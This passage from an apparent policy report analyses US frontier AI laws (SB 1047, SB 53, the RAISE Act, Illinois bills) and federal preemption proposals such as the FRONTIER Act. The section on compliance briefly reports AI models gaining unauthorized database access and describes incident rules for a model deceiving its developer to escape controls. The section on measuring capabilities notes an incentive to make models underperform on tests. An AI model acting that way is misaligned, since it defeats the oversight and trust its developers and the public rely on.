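Election wins are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules, because many of the advertisements were about something else. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future's Democratic arm promoted a candidate in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters could express a clearer opinion on data centers, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures that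 November.

Money can influence a law without deciding an election. AI companies and executives gave about $109,000 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,000 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, according to Citation Needed. Both men held safe seats, so the donors were probably buying goodwill or access. A super PAC can also deter a legislator from sponsoring a bill by threatening to spend against them. White thinks crypto's losses have weakened this threat, but election filings don't record the bills that legislators were afraid to introduce.

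## Who shaped the first state laws on frontier AI?

Legislators and advocacy groups initiated the first state laws on frontier AI, and much of the AI industry opposed them. Companies still influenced the text, mainly by getting duties removed. By contrast, Google brought the first self-driving bill to Nevada, and carmakers brought their own to Michigan.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The compute threshold matched one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on models above it.

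Developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training such a model, be able to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex.

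OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should write such rules. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz feared it would harm open-weight models. Elon Musk supported the bill even though xAI would probably have had to comply with it.

Anthropic offered its support in exchange for amendments. It wanted legislators to drop a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to stop the state from penalizing developers before their models had caused harm. In August 2024 legislators removed the agency and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Few changes to these laws can be traced so clearly to a company's request. Anthropic's argument was reasonable, since nobody knew which precautions worked best. But a penalty after a catastrophe does little for the victims, and the amendment lowered legal risk for Anthropic as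 well as its competitors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it targeted the largest models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. An early version would have covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold, but legislators had removed that clause by the summer under political pressure. The change made it easier for a company to know whether the bill applied, but it also strengthened Newsom's objection.

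### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom then convened a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Li had opposed SB 1047 and co-founded a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz helped fund. In its June 2025 report, the group nevertheless recommended that companies disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers.

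Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. The Senate had passed it 37–0 in May. In July he added disclosure rules for the largest companies, based on the report, and announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The unanimous vote in May is therefore not evidence of whether senators supported those rules.

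Legislators narrowed the bill again in September to address opponents' concerns. They removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to use regulations to change which developers the law covers, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

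Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, even though he had vetoed that bill partly because it regulated models by size.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill was written by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whom the industry's super PAC later spent millions to defeat. Their version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

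New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to replace much of it with language modeled on SB 53. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
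|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the most duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue over $500 million | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each model, summarize risks from internal use for the state | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and a report on each model |
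| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, including those of contractors | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | No special protection beyond general labor law |

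Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $200 million on computing could have owed $20 million for a first violation. Under SB 53, it would owe at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the penalty and 0.002 percent for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A company might still obey to avoid bad publicity, or because one careless release could involve several violations.

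### Where the provisions came from

The Senate's floor analysis names three outside groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Labor unions and many AI safety groups supported it. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, shortly after the last major amendments.

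The outside groups took much of their material from the expert report. For example, the requirements to describe cybersecurity and manage risks from a company's internal use of its own models closely follow the report's recommendations. Other items resemble those in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose.

But the main duty, to publish a safety framework, came from the companies' existing practice. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar documents. The law's findings describe such frameworks as "an industry best practice", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law also lets a developer meet the reporting requirement in a "system card or model card", which leading developers already released with new models. The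 Secure AI Project and its allies presented this overlap as an advantage, arguing that the bill required little compared with what large companies already did voluntarily.

Two other provisions resemble company proposals. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules with possible thresholds of $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in spending on research or equipment. The same month, a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis explains the threshold as a way to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, so the match does not prove that Anthropic supplied the number.

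In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had joined the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a much narrower version. A developer may follow a federal rule on reporting incidents in place of California's, but only if the state has formally designated the federal rule as equivalent or stricter.

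SB 53 also bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, cannot add any. Nevada and Texas gave self-driving companies similar protection from local rules. Nothing shows which company, if any, asked California for the ban.

### Did large developers write the laws to exclude entrants?

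A company that wanted to burden entrants should have favored mandatory audits, whose cost is largely fixed, and a low revenue threshold. Industry opposition instead helped move the laws away from mandatory audits and toward a higher threshold.

The final text of SB 53 spares most entrants. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model, even a very large one, is not a frontier developer, because the definition covers only companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that trains such a model but earns less than $500 million a year must report critical incidents and publish a short report on the model, including its intended uses and the languages it supports. But the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general cannot use it to punish the start-up for failing to do either.

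The additional duties that begin at $500 million in revenue could matter to a firm near the threshold, but writing a safety framework probably costs far less than training a frontier model. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can afford. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would be exempt from the framework requirement, even if it had trained one of the most capable models. Anthropic's alternative threshold, based on research or equipment spending, would have covered it.

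The weaker accusation that the laws burden some large developers more than others is more plausible. For example, xAI had missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing a framework, so it probably had more work to do to comply than Anthropic.

The stronger criticism of industry's influence is that it made the laws too weak. A company must follow its own framework but may decide how demanding to make it. Suppose one developer promises to pause a release whenever a test finds a serious hacking risk, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both find such a risk and release their models anyway, only the first has clearly broken the law. The first developer therefore has a legal reason to weaken its promise, and it may do so as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

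### Models that fall below the threshold

Compute thresholds are attractive because a company can estimate how much computing it will use before it starts training. Legislators in 2024 also had reason to think that the most capable models would need the most computing. But thresholds go out of date. Cheaper chips may bring smaller companies under the law, as Ball warned, and better training methods let companies build equally capable models with less computing, which may then fall below the threshold.

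By late 2026 the second problem looked more serious. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that used 6 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 5 × 10^25 in later training would therefore be covered. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this rule probably does not bring most Claude models under the law, because Anthropic's figure already includes later training. SB 53 does not expressly count the computing that a larger model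 uses to produce training material for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. New York's 2025 bill would have covered some smaller models trained this way.

Anthropic is still covered if it has ever trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, because the definition of a frontier developer has no time limit. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that it has done so. But the company's main duties apply only to its frontier models, so a developer can be covered even if many of its products are not.

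| Developer | Duties for a model above 10^26 operations | Duties for a model at or below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Has trained a frontier model and earns over $500 million | Framework, full report on the model, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Whistleblower protection |
| Has trained a frontier model and earns less | Short report on the model, incident reports | Whistleblower protection |
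| Has never trained or begun a frontier model | Does not apply | None |

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover more models than its reporting requirements because they apply to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size. An Anthropic employee who assesses serious risks could therefore warn the attorney general, with legal protection, about a dangerous model below the threshold, even though Anthropic would not have to publish a report on that model or tell the state about an incident involving it. The law encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily.

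An entrant that uses computing power efficiently may avoid the law altogether. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate, about one-thirtieth of the threshold. A company could become very rich selling models that size and still have no duties under SB 53. The law therefore doesn't shut out such entrants, and it could give them an advantage over incumbents that train larger models.

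The gap will probably grow. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 may have needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, Anthropic could now match that model with about 10^26 operations. The law covers only models that use more than that, so a slightly more efficient version would not be covered.

### Who can change the threshold?

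SB 1047 and the earlier draft of SB 53 would have let state officials update the definition by regulation. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass another bill to make them. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

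A reasonable argument for leaving this decision to legislators is that an agency with the power to redefine who is covered could impose large costs on companies nobody intended to cover. But a new bill gives every affected company another chance to lobby. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but also argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps the definition of "frontier" current.

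The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered and whether outsiders can check. With a compute threshold, a company can generally tell in advance, but outsiders have trouble checking. Nesov previously guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks some of them probably used less than a third of that. If a close observer can be that far off, a regulator would probably need the company's own records.

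*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A falling loss would reveal some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Testing the finished model's capabilities would be more direct, but a company could not know the results before training and might have an incentive to make the model perform badly. Covering any model that exceeds either a compute or a capability threshold would leave fewer gaps.

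New York's office may be able to demand more from the companies it covers. Governor Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But a kill-switch rule for frontier models would not apply to models below 10^26 operations, and covering them would probably require the legislature to amend the statute.

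### What compliance has shown

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no other state has a compliance record yet. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, and other large developers published theirs at about the same time. This shows that the companies could meet the paperwork requirement, which is unsurprising because many had already written similar documents.

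The law's vaguer requirements soon caused a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

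The dispute shows that one benefit of the law is that an outside group can compare a company's public promise with its conduct. It also shows how hard such a promise can be to enforce when the company chose the wording.

Incident reports are harder to assess because they are exempt from California's public records law. The state must publish anonymized summaries from January 1, 2027, but these may leave out many events that the public would consider serious. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Cuéllar co-wrote, notes that since SB 53 passed, AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A developer would usually not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt. It would have to report one in which the model deceived the developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially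 raised the risk of catastrophe. Developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

A low number of reports in January would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a public account of a new attack could help others repeat it, but legislators could require companies to report a much wider range of events confidentially. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share such reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help a state notice patterns that might not be visible in a single company's reports.

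The states also have few people to check what companies send them. California's Department of Justice said it could not enforce SB 53 without extra money, and expected to need eight staff and $2 million a year. In New York, the new office got its first full-time employee in September 2026. It opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Nevada's motor vehicle department was also short of staff in 2011 and borrowed a lawyer from Google.

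### Illinois and the question of liability

Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how the California, New York and Illinois laws all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California may now go further. In November 2026, Newsom's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Binding standards would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that each company sets its own standards.

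Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms, such as the deaths of 100 people, if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. California had not offered developers this protection. OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it.

Such protection can make sense if companies have to meet a demanding standard in return, because they then know what they must do and have a reason to do it. SB 3444 mainly required documents. A developer that published its reports but tested a model negligently could have escaped liability, leaving victims to bear their losses. SB 53 expressly preserves other legal duties and remedies, so a Californian injured by an AI model can still sue under existing law, whether or not the developer published a framework.

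## Who wants federal law to override state AI laws, and why?

By mid-2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, and other states had rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Large AI companies, their investors and the Trump administration want Congress to override some or all of these laws. Many state officials from both parties, unions and safety groups have resisted. The main proposal in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The 2026 bills would override state laws but also add federal requirements.

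### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 for a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The moratorium set no federal safety standard to replace those laws.

A critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the moratorium's definition of "AI system" covered nearly everything a modern computer can do, including driving cars and modeling financial risk. On that reading, the moratorium might have stopped California from enforcing the permit rules it had used against Cruise. The analysis also claimed that the exceptions saved no state laws. Supporters disagreed, because the text exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

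The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt and asked for a national transparency standard instead. That standard would have suited Anthropic, but he was also opposing a measure that would have spared the company from state rules.

Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. Senate Republicans were passing the budget bill under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the moratorium into a funding condition, so states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, negotiated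 a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision, because the compromise had collapsed and senators gained nothing by defending a measure that was about to fail. House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill that December but gave up.

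### What an executive order can do

President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining federal broadband money. He also told the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to use their existing powers to override state laws.

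A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force that the attorney general set up in January 2026 has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Congress has not passed a general statute on frontier AI safety that a state law could conflict with. The government could argue that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs. A free-speech challenge may be stronger against laws that force companies to publish information.

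The funding threat has a similar weakness, because an agency can attach only those grant conditions that Congress has authorized. The threat could still work without a court ruling, because a legislator with a modest AI bill may decide that it isn't worth risking the state's broadband money.

The order did not stop state laws on frontier AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, California's SB 53 took effect in January, and Illinois passed its own law afterwards. The order also asked White House officials to recommend legislation, a tacit admission that only Congress could do what the president wanted.

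In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and prevent fraud, and would still control where companies build data centers. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

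### The June bargain

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the Anthropic model Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support a bill. They released a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. Days earlier, Trump had signed another order, setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

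The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, much as SB 53 does. It would also require independent audits, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53. Every six months, an organization licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The audits would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company can comply by keeping a vague promise.

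Under the draft, a company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. If the true chance is 3 percent, the expected damage is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities that precisely, and a developer that makes the first estimate profits if that estimate is low.

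A bad audit would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have to tell CAISI how it planned to respond, and later tell the auditor what action, "if any," it had taken. The draft sets penalties for refusing an audit, withholding records or lying about the results, but none specifically for failing one. CAISI could require corrective action through its regulations, so the consequences of a bad audit would depend largely on how the agency wrote them.

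Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that broke the rules for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation under SB 53. State attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and sue to enforce the federal rules. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violation, the state would have to wait. An administration reluctant to enforce the rules could therefore delay a strong state case by filing a weak one.

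In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They would keep their general laws, common-law claims, and rules on how people use or sell AI. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, making their main requirements national. It lists two other California laws that the draft would override wholly or partly. One requires developers of any size to summarize their training data, and the other requires large AI services to watermark generated images, audio and video.

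The draft's bar on state laws is much wider than its federal duties, which apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bar covers the development of "any artificial intelligence model". SB 53 currently places few requirements on models below that threshold, but California could amend it to cover them. The draft would prevent this for three years, and only Congress could lower the federal threshold.

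The boundary between development and use could also lead to lawsuits. Under the draft, development includes a company's decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. If a state banned the sale of untested models, it could argue that it was regulating sales, while a developer could argue that the state was dictating its tests before release. California's permits raise the same problem under Latta's self-driving bill.

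### Who disliked the bargain

The draft drew opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut the plan within a week and that the party was split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

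Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned the current floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Carson also helped found Public First, the political network that Anthropic funds, so he is not fully independent of the industry's disputes. He is partly right. States could no longer add to the rules on development, but the federal requirements would be stricter than California's in some respects and would apply nationwide.

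The Institute for Law & AI did not want Congress to pass the draft as written, but thought narrower preemption with stronger federal powers would be a good first step. The bill that followed moved in that direction.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the draft's provisions on frontier developers. According to a press release carried by Capitol Releases, they spent seven weeks gathering comments and narrowed the preemption as a result. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Unlike the June draft, the bill would therefore still allow some state rules on how companies develop models, but it would block the kind of mandatory safety standards that Governor Newsom's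 office began planning in November.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by both revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Reports on models and incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit of whether the company follows it |
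| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Independent assessment of whether the framework is good enough |

A company that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $200 million over three years would need a safety framework under this bill but not under SB 53. A start-up that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still avoid the requirement, because a company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to count as a large developer.

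The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks. It could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it to cover capable models that need less computing.

The most important addition would let the secretary of commerce suspend a frontier model's development, release or use inside the company if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing at which the government would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the company could challenge it in federal court. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by copying the model's abilities into a new one. Violations could cost $10 million a day, according to Trahan's office.

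Companies would get some protection in return, because no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that distrusts the government would probably prefer one procedure with deadlines and a judge to an improvised order from the White House.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed the power to halt a model but objected that the developer would still make the first decision to release it. The group also pointed out that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, and feared that courts might apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. Its other main objection was that the preemption would start immediately and never expire. In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

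### The Senate's version

By September, three senators were negotiating a separate bill: Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and the majority leader, John Thune, who had sponsored the failed self-driving bill of 2017. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, summarizes Reuters' reporting from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would override state AI laws. It would also give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could appeal to a federal court.

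The senators had not published a bill text, and they still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Cruz, who had led the Senate effort for a moratorium the year before, was now discussing a federal power to block models. This is a large change, but it does not show how strict the final bill would be, because a duty of care would do little if companies ran their own tests and nobody checked them.

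| Proposal | Federal duties | State rules it would block | Expiry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | None | Most rules specific to AI | Ten years | Ceiling with no floor |
| Executive order (December 2025) | None | None directly | None | No federal standard |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June 2026) | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | Rules on developing any AI model | Three years, for duties and preemption | Floor for frontier developers, ceiling for everyone |
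| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Similar duties, and a power to suspend models | New duties concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI | None for preemption | Floor and ceiling on the same subject |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty of care, and a power to block models | Not public in detail | Not public | Depends on the text |

### Do state laws burden start-ups most?

Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of rules would hurt small companies most. Representative Scott Peters contrasts the FRONTIER Act's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Scott Franklin says there that the bill would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Neither estimates what the differences between state laws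 cost.

The argument is sound in principle. If studying and following one state's law costs $20,000, fifty unrelated laws would cost $1 million, a far greater burden for a small company than for a large one. But the cost depends on how much the laws differ. New York copied much of its RAISE Act from SB 53, so most of the work a developer does to comply in California also helps it comply in New York. Where the laws set different minimums, a company can often satisfy both by following the stricter one. For example, a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour limit also meets California's usual 15-day limit.

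The argument is especially weak for the frontier laws in California and New York. These laws already exempt small firms from their main duties, so overriding those duties would mostly help large companies. Start-ups would benefit only indirectly, if their suppliers passed on the savings.

Trahan's office has a better example in California's law on training data, which applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as to the largest companies. The June draft would have freed them from it. But most start-ups build products on other companies' models, and the state laws they worry about are more likely to concern how people use AI in hiring, health care or chatbots. The draft would have left those laws in place. So even if the patchwork of state laws is crushing start-ups, neither House bill would do much to help them.

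Congress could protect start-ups by barring states from applying rules on model development to companies below a certain size. States could still regulate the largest developers. This is not the main demand of those who want federal law to override state laws, which suggests that larger companies cite start-ups partly to win sympathy for their own case. But large developers do have a reason to want uniform rules, because states could require incompatible tests of the same model.

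The lobbying fits the prediction that differing state laws unite rivals behind federal preemption. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz compete or disagree on much else, but all want national rules. The largest companies oppose a patchwork of state laws even though smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with it. Anthropic also wants a national standard, but it rejected a moratorium on state laws that did not include one.

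### What if the federal rules come late?

Opponents reply that a ceiling removes the only binding rules if the federal duties are weak. This was plainly true of the 2025 moratorium but is only partly true of the 2026 bills, which would bind companies in every state and require stronger audits than SB 53. The bills could also bring more expertise. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, which received $15 million, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. By comparison, California's Department of Justice expected to need $2 million a year to enforce SB 53.

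Timing is a more serious problem. Under the June draft, states would lose their power on the day the bill became law, but companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. During that year, a company could withdraw a promise it had made under SB 53 without being required to have a framework.

The auditors might not be ready even then. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed because its most important requirements, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, relied on methods that did not yet exist. ARI likewise expects the market for audits to take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act's drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, because the bill would require a yearly report on how many licensed organizations exist and whether they can meet demand.

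To attract auditors, both bills would protect them from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct. Without this protection, most firms might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But an auditor that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful, and the main check on it would be the loss of its license.

Congress could avoid a gap in regulation by letting each state rule stand until a federal rule on the same subject takes effect. Car safety law works this way. Companies would then have a reason to help the government finish its standards quickly. They might dislike the delay, but a company that mainly wants uniform rules would lose little by waiting for the federal ones.

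### Is a three-year limit a good compromise?

The June draft would have ended preemption after three years, which addressed some fears about it. Trahan's office argued that the limit would force Congress to stay engaged as the technology and case law changed. This aim is reasonable because AI is changing quickly and first rules are hard to remove. Companies that liked the federal ceiling would need a new bill to keep it beyond the three years.

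But the federal duties would expire on the same day as the preemption. Companies would have a year to prepare, so states would be barred for 36 months in exchange for at most 24 months of required frameworks. Developers would face about four rounds of audits before the requirement ended, by which time auditors might have only just learned to do the job well.

If the preemption and the federal duties expire together, both sides have a reason to negotiate a renewal, since companies would lose their protection from state laws and the public would lose the federal duties. If Congress did nothing, states could probably enforce their old laws again, although some might have dismissed staff or repealed the laws by then. If only the preemption expired, companies would have more to lose from a deadlock because the federal duties would still apply to them. The FRONTIER Act instead made preemption permanent,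 so its critics won narrower wording but lost the expiry date.

Congress may also fail to renew a law for unrelated reasons. The June draft would have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. According to Roll Call, a long-term renewal had stalled partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. If AI safety rules had an expiry date, legislators could likewise use their renewal as leverage in other disputes.

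### After the November elections

Democrats will control the House from January 2027. The FRONTIER Act and any bill that Senate negotiators introduce will expire with the current Congress unless they pass first. Supporters of preemption could still try to attach it to other legislation in December, as they tried to do in 2025.

The new majority makes a ceiling without strong federal duties much less likely. House Democrats had already formed a panel, including Ted Lieu of California, to consider which AI policies to take up if they won, Roll Call reports. They could write a federal floor that lets states keep or add stricter rules. That would answer the main objection of the safety groups and state officials, but it would give large developers little of the uniformity they want. The bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override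 a veto.

The Democrats who worked on the FRONTIER Act may prefer to continue with a bill that both parties helped write. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could become law. States may not wait for Congress. If California adopts mandatory safety standards first, large developers will have more to gain from a federal limit on state rules, and more reason to accept strict federal duties in exchange.

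## Do governments weaken AI rules to attract companies?

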